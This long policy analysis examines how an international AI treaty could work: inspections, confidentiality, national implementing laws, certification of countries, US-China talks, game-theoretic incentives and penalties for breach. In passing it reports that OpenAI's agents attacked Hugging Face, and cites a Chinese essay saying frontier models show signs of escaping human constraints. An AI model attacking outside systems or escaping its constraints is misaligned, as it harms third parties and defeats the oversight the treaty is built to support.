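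The IAEA publishes its budget and an annual statement on safeguards, but its Board meets in private and receives a fuller report. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) is marked "For official use only", although a copy is on a law blog. The agency sometimes releases restricted documents itself. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) has the same marking but is on the agency's website.

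The public statement is useful because the agency says how much it knows. The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* distinguishes a finding that a state's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use from the broader finding that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For the broader finding, the agency must find no sign of undeclared material or activities. According to the EU's 2026 statement to the Board, the agency had reached the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had accepted the necessary inspections. Proving that nothing is hidden is evidently hard even for uranium. An AI agency might soon be able to say that declared clusters complied, but it should be much slower to say that there were no undeclared clusters.

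The agency also needs to be able to report that it could not determine whether a state had complied. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. If an agency could report only "compliant" or "in breach", it would be under pressure to clear any state that kept its inspectors out.

The IAEA's confidentiality rules are strict. *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), a letter from Iran that the agency circulated, quotes them. Under Iran's agreement, only the Board and staff who need the information may see specific findings. Even summaries about nuclear material can be released only if the Board decides to do so and the states concerned consent. Inspectors can examine especially sensitive designs on Iranian premises without taking copies. Iran complains that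 reports have repeatedly reached the Western press before Board meetings. This is only Iran's account, and it has its own reasons to want less publicity, but a state that expects leaks will tell inspectors less.

Under a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, a decision to withhold information from the public does not necessarily keep it from the IAEA. An AI treaty should have the same rule, or developers could use trade secrecy to block inspections.

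### What an AI agency should publish

| Public | Shared among parties | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, votes and reasons for decisions | Exact locations of clusters and numbers of chips | Model weights, code and training data |
| Budget, funders and staff members' financial interests | Full inspection reports, without trade secrets | Dangerous test questions and detailed answers |
| Findings for each country, including "could not tell" | Details of incidents that other states need to protect themselves | Layouts of military sites |
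| Number of inspections, refusals and complaints | Evidence behind an alleged violation | Names of whistleblowers |

The hardest publication decision is whether to release the register. Releasing it would let journalists and researchers look for sites missing from it, but would also give an attacker a list of targets. Anyone can already see the largest data centres from above, so the agency could list those individually and publish only national totals for the rest.

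Sealed material should stay at the developer's site wherever possible, so that inspectors have no copies to leak. The chemical weapons treaty has an *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information ("Confidentiality Annex")*, with rules for staff, inspections and alleged leaks. An AI treaty would need something similar, and should also require a stated reason and an expiry date for each restriction. It should not copy the rule requiring a state's consent to publish a summary, because a government found in breach would refuse.

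### Trusting a body that keeps secrets

Governments that can see the restricted files may come to trust the agency, but citizens can't see the files and would need someone independent to check on their behalf.

Outside auditors could do some of this. Ansari describes a scheme with four levels of assurance for AI audits. The highest level includes short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware to catch active deception, but the scheme's designers say that level is not yet feasible. In a simpler test of the agency, a few governments could leave ten clusters off their declarations with the auditors' knowledge, and the auditors could publish how many the inspectors found. This would give the public evidence of the agency's competence without revealing any developer's secrets.

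An inspector general is a permanent internal investigator with access to sealed files. The UN has had a similar office since 1994. The weakness of such an office is that it depends on the people it investigates. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 American inspectors general in one night. An AI agency's members could reduce this risk by electing the inspector general for a single term and granting the right to publish findings without the director's approval.

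An auditor or inspector general can't cancel an unlawful decision, so the agency would also need a court. Christoph's design includes a tribunal, but it can do little if the losing side never learns the case against it. In 2001, the UN Security Council listed a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, as a suspected financier of terrorism, and the EU froze his assets. In 2008, the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him because he had not seen the evidence and could not answer it. The following year, the Security Council created an ombudsperson's office for such cases.

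An AI tribunal could let lawyers with security clearance see sealed evidence and argue for the developer, as some British courts do. The lawyer usually cannot discuss that evidence with the client, so the tribunal should at least tell the developer the main accusation. The tribunal would also have to rule quickly. In 2002, members of the OPCW dismissed its director, José Bustani, under American pressure. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful in 2003 and awarded him compensation, but by then his successor had been in office for a year.

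## How a treaty rule would reach a company

An international tribunal or inspectorate would have no direct power over OpenAI or DeepSeek, because treaties bind the states that join them. Suppose a treaty forbids training a model with more than a certain amount of compute, and a company in a member state does it anyway. The state may have broken the treaty, but the company has broken the law only if the state has made the limit part of national law.

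Getting from a treaty to a company usually takes six steps:

1. The government signs the treaty.
2. It ratifies the treaty, which binds the state towards the other members once the treaty is in force.
3. The legislature passes an implementing statute, which turns the state's promise into duties for people and companies.
4. The government names a national authority to collect companies' reports and deal with the international agency.
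5. The law gives inspectors a right to enter, and says what happens if a company refuses.
6. The law sets penalties, and courts hear appeals.

Some countries, such as the Netherlands, let courts apply a clear treaty rule without a statute. Even there, a prosecutor normally needs a national law that defines the crime and its punishment. A state that ratifies a treaty but passes no law can expect complaints from other members, but nobody can fine its companies for breaking the treaty's rules until it does.

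### The United States, the EU and China

In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent to a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can block one. Even with their consent, a treaty may not bind a company. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty is enforceable as domestic law only if its terms show that it was intended to be or Congress has passed a statute to implement it. An AI treaty with licences and fines would almost certainly need a statute, which would also require a majority in both chambers.

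A president can avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, either with the approval of ordinary majorities in Congress or alone. A president who acts alone can promise only what existing law allows. That might include refusing to export chips to certain countries, but not creating a new crime or requiring a licence for training. The next president can also abandon the agreement. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement by executive action in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

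The EU can bind companies in all 27 member states with one regulation. The Commission negotiates a treaty, the European Parliament consents and the member governments conclude it. The AI Act already has a regulator, fines and a duty to give notice, so the EU could carry out much of an AI treaty by amending the Act. But the Act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, which EU law leaves to the member states, so a treaty that covered military training runs would need separate national laws.

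The Standing Committee of China's legislature decides on ratification, and the cabinet can issue binding regulations by itself. According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the cabinet issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, two years before China ratified the treaty. The industry ministry runs the national office for the treaty, and provinces and some cities and counties have their own offices. China could probably bind its developers faster than the United States could. But foreign governments would find it harder to tell whether officials were enforcing the rules against a favoured company, since Chinese courts and newspapers answer to the same party as the regulator.

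### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has gone through all six steps, in an industry made up mostly of private companies. Its Article VII, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site (*Article VII National Implementation Measures*), requires each state to prohibit "natural and legal persons" on its territory, which includes companies, from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do. Each state must back the prohibition with criminal law, name a national authority and tell the OPCW what laws it has passed.

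States must also apply their criminal law to their own citizens abroad, but Article VII does not extend that duty to companies. If an AI treaty copied this wording, a developer could train a forbidden model through a foreign subsidiary, and only its staff who were citizens of member states would risk prosecution.

The United States took nearly seven years to turn the convention into rules for industry. It signed in January 1993, the Senate consented in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, and the Commerce Department published the rules at the end of 1999. Companies had been involved from the start and mostly supported the treaty, so an AI treaty that developers opposed could take longer.

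The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 1998) applies to any "person", including corporations. It also addresses a fear AI developers would share, that inspectors will leak trade secrets. A company can sue the US government for compensation. If it presents enough initial evidence that an inspector took or revealed its secrets, the government must disprove the claim and cannot plead immunity. A foreign inspector whose leak costs the government money faces at least ten years of American sanctions.

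Officials must seek consent from the owner or whoever is in charge of the site before an inspection, according to the text on GovInfo, the US government's document site. If the owner refuses, officials can ask a judge for a warrant. A challenge inspection, which another state must request, requires a criminal search warrant if the owner withholds consent, according to OpenJurist's *22 USC 6725*. Requiring a warrant protects the company's constitutional rights but could delay inspectors who need to arrive before someone deletes the evidence.

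The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention makes it illegal to wilfully refuse entry to inspectors. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site gives the civil penalty as up to $25,000 for each day, which is trivial for a large AI developer. A worse problem is that the law lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, although the convention gives states no such right to refuse a challenge inspection. If Congress put the same exception in an AI law, a president could use it to keep inspectors out of almost any frontier data centre.

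Routine inspections of industry work well enough that they are now ordinary. The OPCW sorts chemicals by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. The table uses 2024 figures from OPCW (2025).

| Type of plant | Example of a chemical | Inspections | Average inspector-days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 42 | 18 |
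| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and once as a weapon | 10 | 10 |
| Other plants | Ordinary organic chemicals | 137 | 8 |

More than two-thirds of these 200 inspections were at plants in the last group, which had declared no listed chemicals for that inspection but might have equipment able to make them. An AI agency could likewise make short visits to many ordinary data centres and longer ones to the few that train frontier models. China had received 710 OPCW inspections of all kinds by March 2025, so it lets foreign inspectors in under a treaty it has accepted. But no state requested a challenge inspection in 2024. The chemical treaty is therefore much better evidence that companies will tolerate routine visits than that governments will confront a suspected cheat.

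By July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, about a third of its parties had not shown that they had even the minimum national laws in place. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) found that 166 of the 193 parties had reported adopting legislation, but only 130 had laws covering all the basic measures. Of the 27 that had not reported any legislation, only nine had answered that year's request for information. These figures rely on states' own reports.

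Gaps in national law would matter little for AI while the countries without laws had no large data centres, but they would matter more if developers started building in countries because their laws were weak. A treaty could prevent this by denying a state AI chips until its implementing law was in force.

### A treaty that leaves companies to each state

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty that requires much less of companies. Under it, AI activities must be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its rules apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state must "address" the risks but can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures".

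Two states could therefore ratify the same text and give their developers very different duties. One might require every company to assess its models' effects on human rights, while the other relied on guidance and existing consumer law. The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy, so a frontier training run would often fall outside it. The convention creates a conference of the parties to review progress, but no inspectorate.

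By mid-2026, at least 16 countries and the EU had signed the convention, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but China had not. It takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. It appears not to have reached that point by June 2026, when the Council's assembly was still urging governments to ratify. The treaty has evidently been slow to take effect even though it lets governments choose how to treat companies.

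### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed requiring countries to pass strong laws before they get the benefits of membership. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards and certify countries that had adopted and could enforce them. It would not certify companies or individual models, and national regulators would continue to deal with developers.

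Under one version, a certified country would have to license three things:

- Models trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10²⁴ FLOP. This is MIRI's limit, but here developers could exceed it with permission.
- Companies that carry out large training runs.
- Data centres with more than, say, 1,000 AI chips, which could not serve unlicensed companies or projects.

Certified countries would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries or sell them advanced chips. To keep its certificate, a country might have to put both restrictions into its own law. This requirement is clever because governments usually want others to bear the cost of punishing an offender, but under this plan a government that kept trading with the offender would risk its own certificate.

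The plan also avoids some of the difficulty of ratification. Trager and colleagues note that the IAIO would not need specific treaty powers, because national trade laws would enforce its decisions. In the United States, Congress could pass such a law by ordinary majorities, although a president could veto it. Trager and colleagues think governments could agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit. That seems optimistic, since the trade laws would take longer and much of the world would wait to see whether the countries with the largest markets passed them.

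Aviation works in a similar way. ICAO publishes its audits of each country's regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses regulators against ICAO's standards and can restrict a country's airlines if its regulator falls short. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico for this reason, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States for more than two years. This gave Mexico a strong reason to fix its regulator, but it also hurt airlines with good safety records.

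Aviation regulators can rely on governments not wanting their own airliners to crash, but a government might secretly want its AI developer to cheat and get ahead. An auditor who checks laws, budgets and licensing files could certify such a country by mistake. Trager and colleagues also limit their plan to civilian AI, so a developer could escape the licence by training the same model under a defence ministry's direct authority. They accept this limit because they expect military agreements to take longer, but it leaves out the kind of project that rivals fear most.

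National regulation keeps secrets better because foreign officials would not need to see a developer's code. The IAIO would inspect companies itself only if their government asked. Inspection on request would suit a small country with one large data centre and no experts. But other governments would have to trust the home regulator, so rivals would probably also want the stronger checks described earlier.

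#### Could import bans work for AI?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used trade in much the same way. From 1990, its parties could not import the main chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export them to those countries. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Scher and colleagues note that the United States put its obligations into national law by amending the Clean Air Act. Every UN member eventually joined, though money for poorer countries and the arrival of affordable substitutes also helped.

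In 1993 the parties considered banning goods that were made with the chemicals but no longer contained them, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, and decided that a ban was not feasible. AI has this problem on a much larger scale. A customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design its brakes. Trager and colleagues' ban on goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries would therefore be very hard to enforce if governments read it broadly. Blocking chip sales and paid access to models would be easier.

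An uncertified country could also complain to the World Trade Organization that the ban was discriminatory. Members could invoke exceptions for security or the protection of human life, and their case would be stronger if they held their own companies to the same standard.

### A training run in a member state

Suppose an AI treaty requires a licence for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and combines the chemical treaty's inspections with Trager and colleagues' certificates. A developer in a member state plans a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s. At the chip speed used in the earlier calculations, the run should take about 23 days.

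National law would require the developer to notify its national authority 90 days in advance. British chemical law offers a model. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, Britain uses information from companies in its declarations to the OPCW, which for the most dangerous chemicals are due at least 90 days before the year begins. For AGI, the national authority would send the agency a summary and keep the code within the country.

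The regulator reviews the developer's security and safety plans before deciding whether to grant a licence. The licence permits 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and requires tests before anyone uses the model. If the regulator refuses, the developer can appeal to a national court, which applies the statute.

National officials and the agency's inspectors inspect the site together. If the developer turns them away, the officials get a warrant. The inspectors find that the chips ran at full speed for 35 days instead of 23, for a total of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model was still improving, and the developer had decided to keep training it.

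**Finding of breach.** The national regulator decides whether the company broke its licence, and the company can contest that decision in court. The international agency separately decides whether the state enforced the treaty rule. A state that caught the overrun and acted on it has complied with the treaty, even though the company broke its licence.

If a developer breaks the rule, the regulator fines it and suspends its licence, and nobody may use the model until it passes the tests. National statute sets the size of the fine, so the treaty should set a minimum. Otherwise, a government could technically meet its obligations with a fine too small to affect the developer.

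Other member states bar the developer from selling the model in their markets while its licence is suspended. If the home government protects the developer, the agency sets a deadline and then withdraws the country's certificate. If the country's AI companies earn $40 billion a year in other member states, and the extra training was worth $1 billion to the developer, the rest of the industry has a strong reason to demand enforcement. However, customers abroad would also lose services, and their governments might hesitate to cut off a supplier they depended on.

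### The same run in a non-member state

If the developer is in a country that has not joined the treaty, most of the process has no legal basis, because a treaty creates no duties for a state without its consent.

| Step | Member state | Non-member state |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | National law requires it | Fails: the developer need tell nobody |
| Licence | The regulator can refuse or set conditions | Fails, unless the country has a similar law of its own |
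| Inspection | Inspectors can enter, with a warrant if necessary | Fails: outsiders have only satellites, intelligence and informants |
| Finding of breach | The regulator and the agency both decide | Fails: the agency can publish suspicions, but there is no duty to breach |
| Penalty | Fine, suspension or prosecution | Mostly fails: members can reach only their own citizens and assets on their territory |
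| Foreign markets | Members refuse the model, or decertify the state | Works if the developer needs those markets or new chips |

If the developer's country has not joined the treaty, the rule's reach depends on trade. A developer that earns 60% of its revenue in member states may apply for a licence voluntarily or press its government to join, while one that earns 5% there can ignore them. A ban on chip exports would stop the developer from expanding, but would come too late if it already had the 100,000 chips. Import rules would do little about a model published for free, since people in member states could download it within minutes.

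Members could block some ways around the treaty. Their licensed data centres would refuse to rent computing power to the developer, and members could prosecute their own citizens who worked on the training run. The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar rules on trade. The OPCW's checklist for legislators, *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation*, says companies may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to someone in another member state. Members also stopped trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members after 28 April 2000, according to vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*.

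Taiwan would need special treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips but might be unable to join, since most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements, under which the IAEA inspects Taiwanese sites through an agreement that also involves the United States. The Montreal Protocol is another useful precedent, because its parties may trade with a non-member they have found to be in full compliance.

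The UN Security Council could require states to pass laws even if they haven't joined a treaty. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 ordered every state, whether or not it had joined the relevant treaties, to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require every country to license large training runs. It would affect developers only through national laws and regulators, and any of the Council's five permanent members could veto it.

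## Whether the United States and China would join, and what follows a breach

A treaty on frontier AI would need the United States and China far more than any other country. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have the strongest public models, are American. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind those. Most of the world's AI computing power is also in these two countries. By Gomes's figures, inspectors could reach about 85% of that computing power if every country but China joined, 25% if only the United States stayed out, and 10% if both did.

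Each country also depends on supplies that the other can cut off. American companies design most advanced AI chips, and the US government decides which ones China may buy. In November 2026 the best chip it allowed was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He was defending American restrictions, so he may have overstated the gap. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which electronics makers need, and it had suspended its export controls on them only until November 2026 (DigiChina, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*).

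### What the two governments have agreed, and what they have only said

American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in September 2026 during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and both governments published what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. The governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese text calls it AI.

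Neither text defines an incident. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, lists what the governments still had to settle: which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one side fails to report. Chinese negotiators told 玉渊谭天 that they had run short of time in September and left the specifics for November.

A channel between governments also depends on what the governments know. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the Chinese government might have learned of the attack before the American government knew enough to warn it. The channel therefore needs national laws that require developers to report escapes promptly, including those that harm nobody.

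It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to compare methods of testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A caption published with Gilad Abiri's Caixin column on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as scheduled for that month. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced a result.

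Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. In Xinhua's vaguer account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but he does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. When Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included this in their published accounts. Until China confirms the Shenzhen understanding in the same way, it is safer to treat it as Bessent's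 description of a conversation.

China says it wants global rules for AI. Asked in September whether dialogue with the United States was enough to govern AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wanted the UN to be the main channel and would also keep talking to the Americans, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In July 2025, China had proposed its own body, a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The proposal puts more weight on coordinating rules and helping developing countries use AI than on inspections.

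The most striking Chinese warning appeared in November 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The party controls the journal, so its leaders were at least willing to let officials read this. But the essay does not commit China to anything, and a country that is behind has an interest in persuading the country ahead to slow down. An offer to let American inspectors into a Chinese data centre would be much better evidence that China would join an agency.

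| Subject | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in writing, with one round held in September |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed in writing, but "incident" has no published definition |
| Comparing pre-release tests | An American expectation |
| Human involvement in major military action | Agreed, according to Bessent; absent from China's account |
| AI under human control | Xi's stated aim, with no rule attached |
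| The UN as the main channel | China's position, which the Trump administration rejects |
| Inspections or limits on training | Neither government has offered them |

### How belief about the risk changes the choice

Suppose each government must decide whether to restrain its developers or race, without knowing what the other will do. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race. A government that restrains while the other races gets 0. The payoff from racing alone depends on what the government thinks will happen to the winner.

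| This government's choice | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if it expects the winner to stay in control | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if it thinks the winner may lose control | 2 | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 4, racing is always better, because a government gets 4 instead of 3 when the other restrains and 1 instead of 0 when the other races. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone is worth 2, the game is a stag hunt, and the better choice depends on the chance *p* that the other government restrains. Restraint is then worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half.

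A fairly small change in the estimated risk of losing control can turn one game into the other. Suppose joint restraint is worth 3, winning and keeping control is worth 4, and winning but losing control is worth −16. At a 5% chance of losing control, racing alone is worth 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 16 = 3, the same as joint restraint. At 10%, it is worth 2. Two governments that want the same things could therefore choose differently because one puts the risk at 2% and the other at 10%.

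An agreement requires both governments to be worried about the danger. A confident government will race whatever the other does, and a worried government that knows this will race too, because its payoff is then 1 instead of 0. If Trump means it when he calls the existential threat a hoax, convincing Xi of the danger would not be enough to produce an agreement.

Even confident governments may choose restraint if they face the choice repeatedly. If each restrains itself until it catches the other racing, and then races in every later round, a government that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in each round after that, instead of 3 every time. Restraint is worth more if a government values each round more than a third as much as the one before. But the threat of retaliation won't deter a government that expects to win permanently before anyone notices, so the speed of detection matters a great deal.

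The model gives both countries the same payoffs, although the United States is ahead. It treats each government as a single decision-maker, although companies, armed forces and voters want different things, and it leaves out every other country. Its biggest flaw may be that the payoffs of 0 and 1 are fixed. If a race between two powers is likely to kill everyone, 1 is far too high a payoff for racing, but 0 is also too high for a government that restrains itself alone, since its rival's system could kill its people too. Hatz describes a more detailed model by Stafford and colleagues, in which the danger is especially high when rivals are closely matched. In that model, spending on safety can raise the risk because it encourages governments to deploy immature systems sooner.

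### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1946 and failed to agree. Under Bernard Baruch's plan for an international atomic authority, no permanent member of the Security Council could have used its veto to protect a state that broke the rules. Most UN members were then friendly to the United States, so the Soviet Union would have given a pro-American majority the power to punish it.

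The two governments also disagreed about who should go first, and each proposed an order that would keep it safe if the other cheated. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working, which required inspectors inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban first, with all existing bombs destroyed within three months, when only the United States had any.

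Neither government had much reason to trust the other. The Americans tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks, and the Soviet Union was secretly building its own bomb, which it first tested in 1949. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council.

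According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals cannot be expected to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They think the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop further countries getting the bomb. An AI treaty that froze compute at its present level would leave the United States with five times as much as China. MIRI's agreement partly avoids this, because a bigger cluster would not entitle anyone to a bigger training run. But American companies would keep the better models and more chips to run them on.

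The dispute over who goes first looks easier to solve for AI, since governments can declare data centres a few at a time. Each could name ten on the same day, let the other inspect them, and continue only if the inspections went well. A government cheated at the first step would have lost little. Giving up a veto is harder, because neither country is likely to let a majority of other states decide its punishment. A workable treaty therefore probably needs penalties that start without a vote.

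### What the IAEA could and could not do

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Their samples showed that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the Board referred the case to the Security Council. Under a deal with the United States, North Korea then kept its main reactor shut for eight years while inspectors monitored it. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT the next month, and tested a bomb in 2006.

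An Iranian exile group exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The IAEA's Board found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and the first UN sanctions followed 15 months later. A 2015 deal set tight limits on enrichment, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to them. The United States left the deal in 2018 anyway, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites nine days after that.

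Inspectors with good access caught false accounts and confirmed true ones, but they could not force their way into a site, keep a state in the treaty or stop a great power from abandoning a deal that was working. Both these countries were also much weaker than the United States or China.

A breach involving AI would leave less time to respond. In 15 months, the time between the Board's finding on Iran and the first sanctions, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could complete nearly four training runs at Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

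The 2015 deal with Iran included a way around both the delay and the veto. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could block that vote, so the veto helped the side that wanted sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, although Russia and China refused to accept the result. An AI treaty could copy it with a shorter deadline, so that chip sales to a state that refused an inspection would stop after, say, three days unless members voted to continue them.

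### What an agency could do about a state

| Response | What the offender loses | Why people dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Votes and access to shared research | A country with its own frontier developers may not care |
| Denial of chips and trade | New hardware and foreign customers | It does not stop chips already installed, and it hurts suppliers |
| Financial sanctions | Foreign money and business | They harm ordinary people, and few countries could impose them on the United States |
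| Referral to the Security Council | Trade or assets, if the Council orders measures | The United States and China can veto them |
| Resumed training by others | The benefit of everyone else's restraint | It restarts the race |
| Sabotage or force | The project itself | It could start a war between nuclear powers |

Suspension is easy to impose but rarely enough on its own. In 2007 the IAEA suspended 22 of its 55 aid projects involving Iran, but Iran went on enriching uranium. An AI treaty should require a suspended state to keep admitting inspectors, because otherwise suspending a state for hiding something would also end inspections there.

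Denying chips would work best against countries that import all of them. It is a weaker threat to China, because the United States already withholds its best chips even though China has broken no AI treaty. According to AsiaOne, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again in the week of the Shenzhen summit, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. An agency could instead offer to restore some of China's access to chips in return for inspections, which might interest China more than any penalty would. American officials who see the chip controls as the basis of their country's lead would probably object.

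Nobody has comparable leverage over the United States. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could in principle stop supplying the machines, memory and chips that American developers need. But ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in California, whose export the US government could block in return, and the Asian suppliers rely on American military protection. If either the United States or China breached the agreement, the realistic penalty is that the other would resume training. That may deter a government that fears a race, but a government confident of winning one would have little reason to stop.

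The proposals differ most on the use of force. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival governments could each sabotage an AI project that aimed at dominance, so nobody would dare to start one. Baum and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, suggest threatening retaliation against anyone who attacks important AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers could coexist. These ideas conflict because a government cannot promise to retaliate for every attack on its data centres and also accept such attacks as a legitimate way to enforce a treaty.

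MIRI's agreement takes the same side as Hendrycks and colleagues, since its parties promise not to retaliate if another state destroys a superintelligence project. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to keep this promise after a missile strike on its territory. The attacker might also have misread the evidence and bombed a permitted project. A cyberattack that damaged a cluster without killing anyone would be less likely to start a war, but the owner could repair the damage and hide the next cluster better. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret weapons programme. Force might be worth considering against a small state that was clearly about to build something catastrophic, but using it routinely to punish great powers could cause the disaster that the treaty was meant to prevent.

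### Starting without one or both powers

Some treaties have begun without important countries and gained them later. China and France already had nuclear weapons when the NPT took effect in 1970, and neither joined until 1992. But the United States and the Soviet Union were members from the start.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is closer to what an AI coalition would face, because the United States, China and Russia all stayed out. Most countries joined, and the treaty helped make the weapon disreputable. After Russia invaded Ukraine, five members that border Russia decided the restriction had become too risky and left. One of them was Finland, which later launched, with Norway, the call for control of frontier AI. Governments that accept a limit their rival rejects may drop it when they no longer feel safe.

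What a coalition could achieve depends on who was missing:

- **Without either power**, members could test models before allowing them on their markets, share incident reports and inspect one another's data centres. They could not stop a frontier training run in California or Beijing.
- **Without China**, members could bind the leading developers and control most of the chip supply. Hatz summarises O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict essential supplies to countries outside. China might see this as another attempt to keep it behind, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that such clubs can deepen global inequality.
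- **Without the United States**, members could set rules for the Chinese open models that people use in many countries. The strongest developers would be outside, and American allies would be reluctant to join a body led by China.

A coalition that included the United States but not China would reduce the danger most, at least while American companies are ahead, but it would need the American government's support. A coalition without either country could start now. Its most useful project would be a trial of inspections, since nobody has yet shown that they work for AI. Norway, Canada and France, for instance, could register their clusters, let one another's inspectors in, and publish what the inspectors missed. They could invite American and Chinese observers to see how much an inspection reveals.

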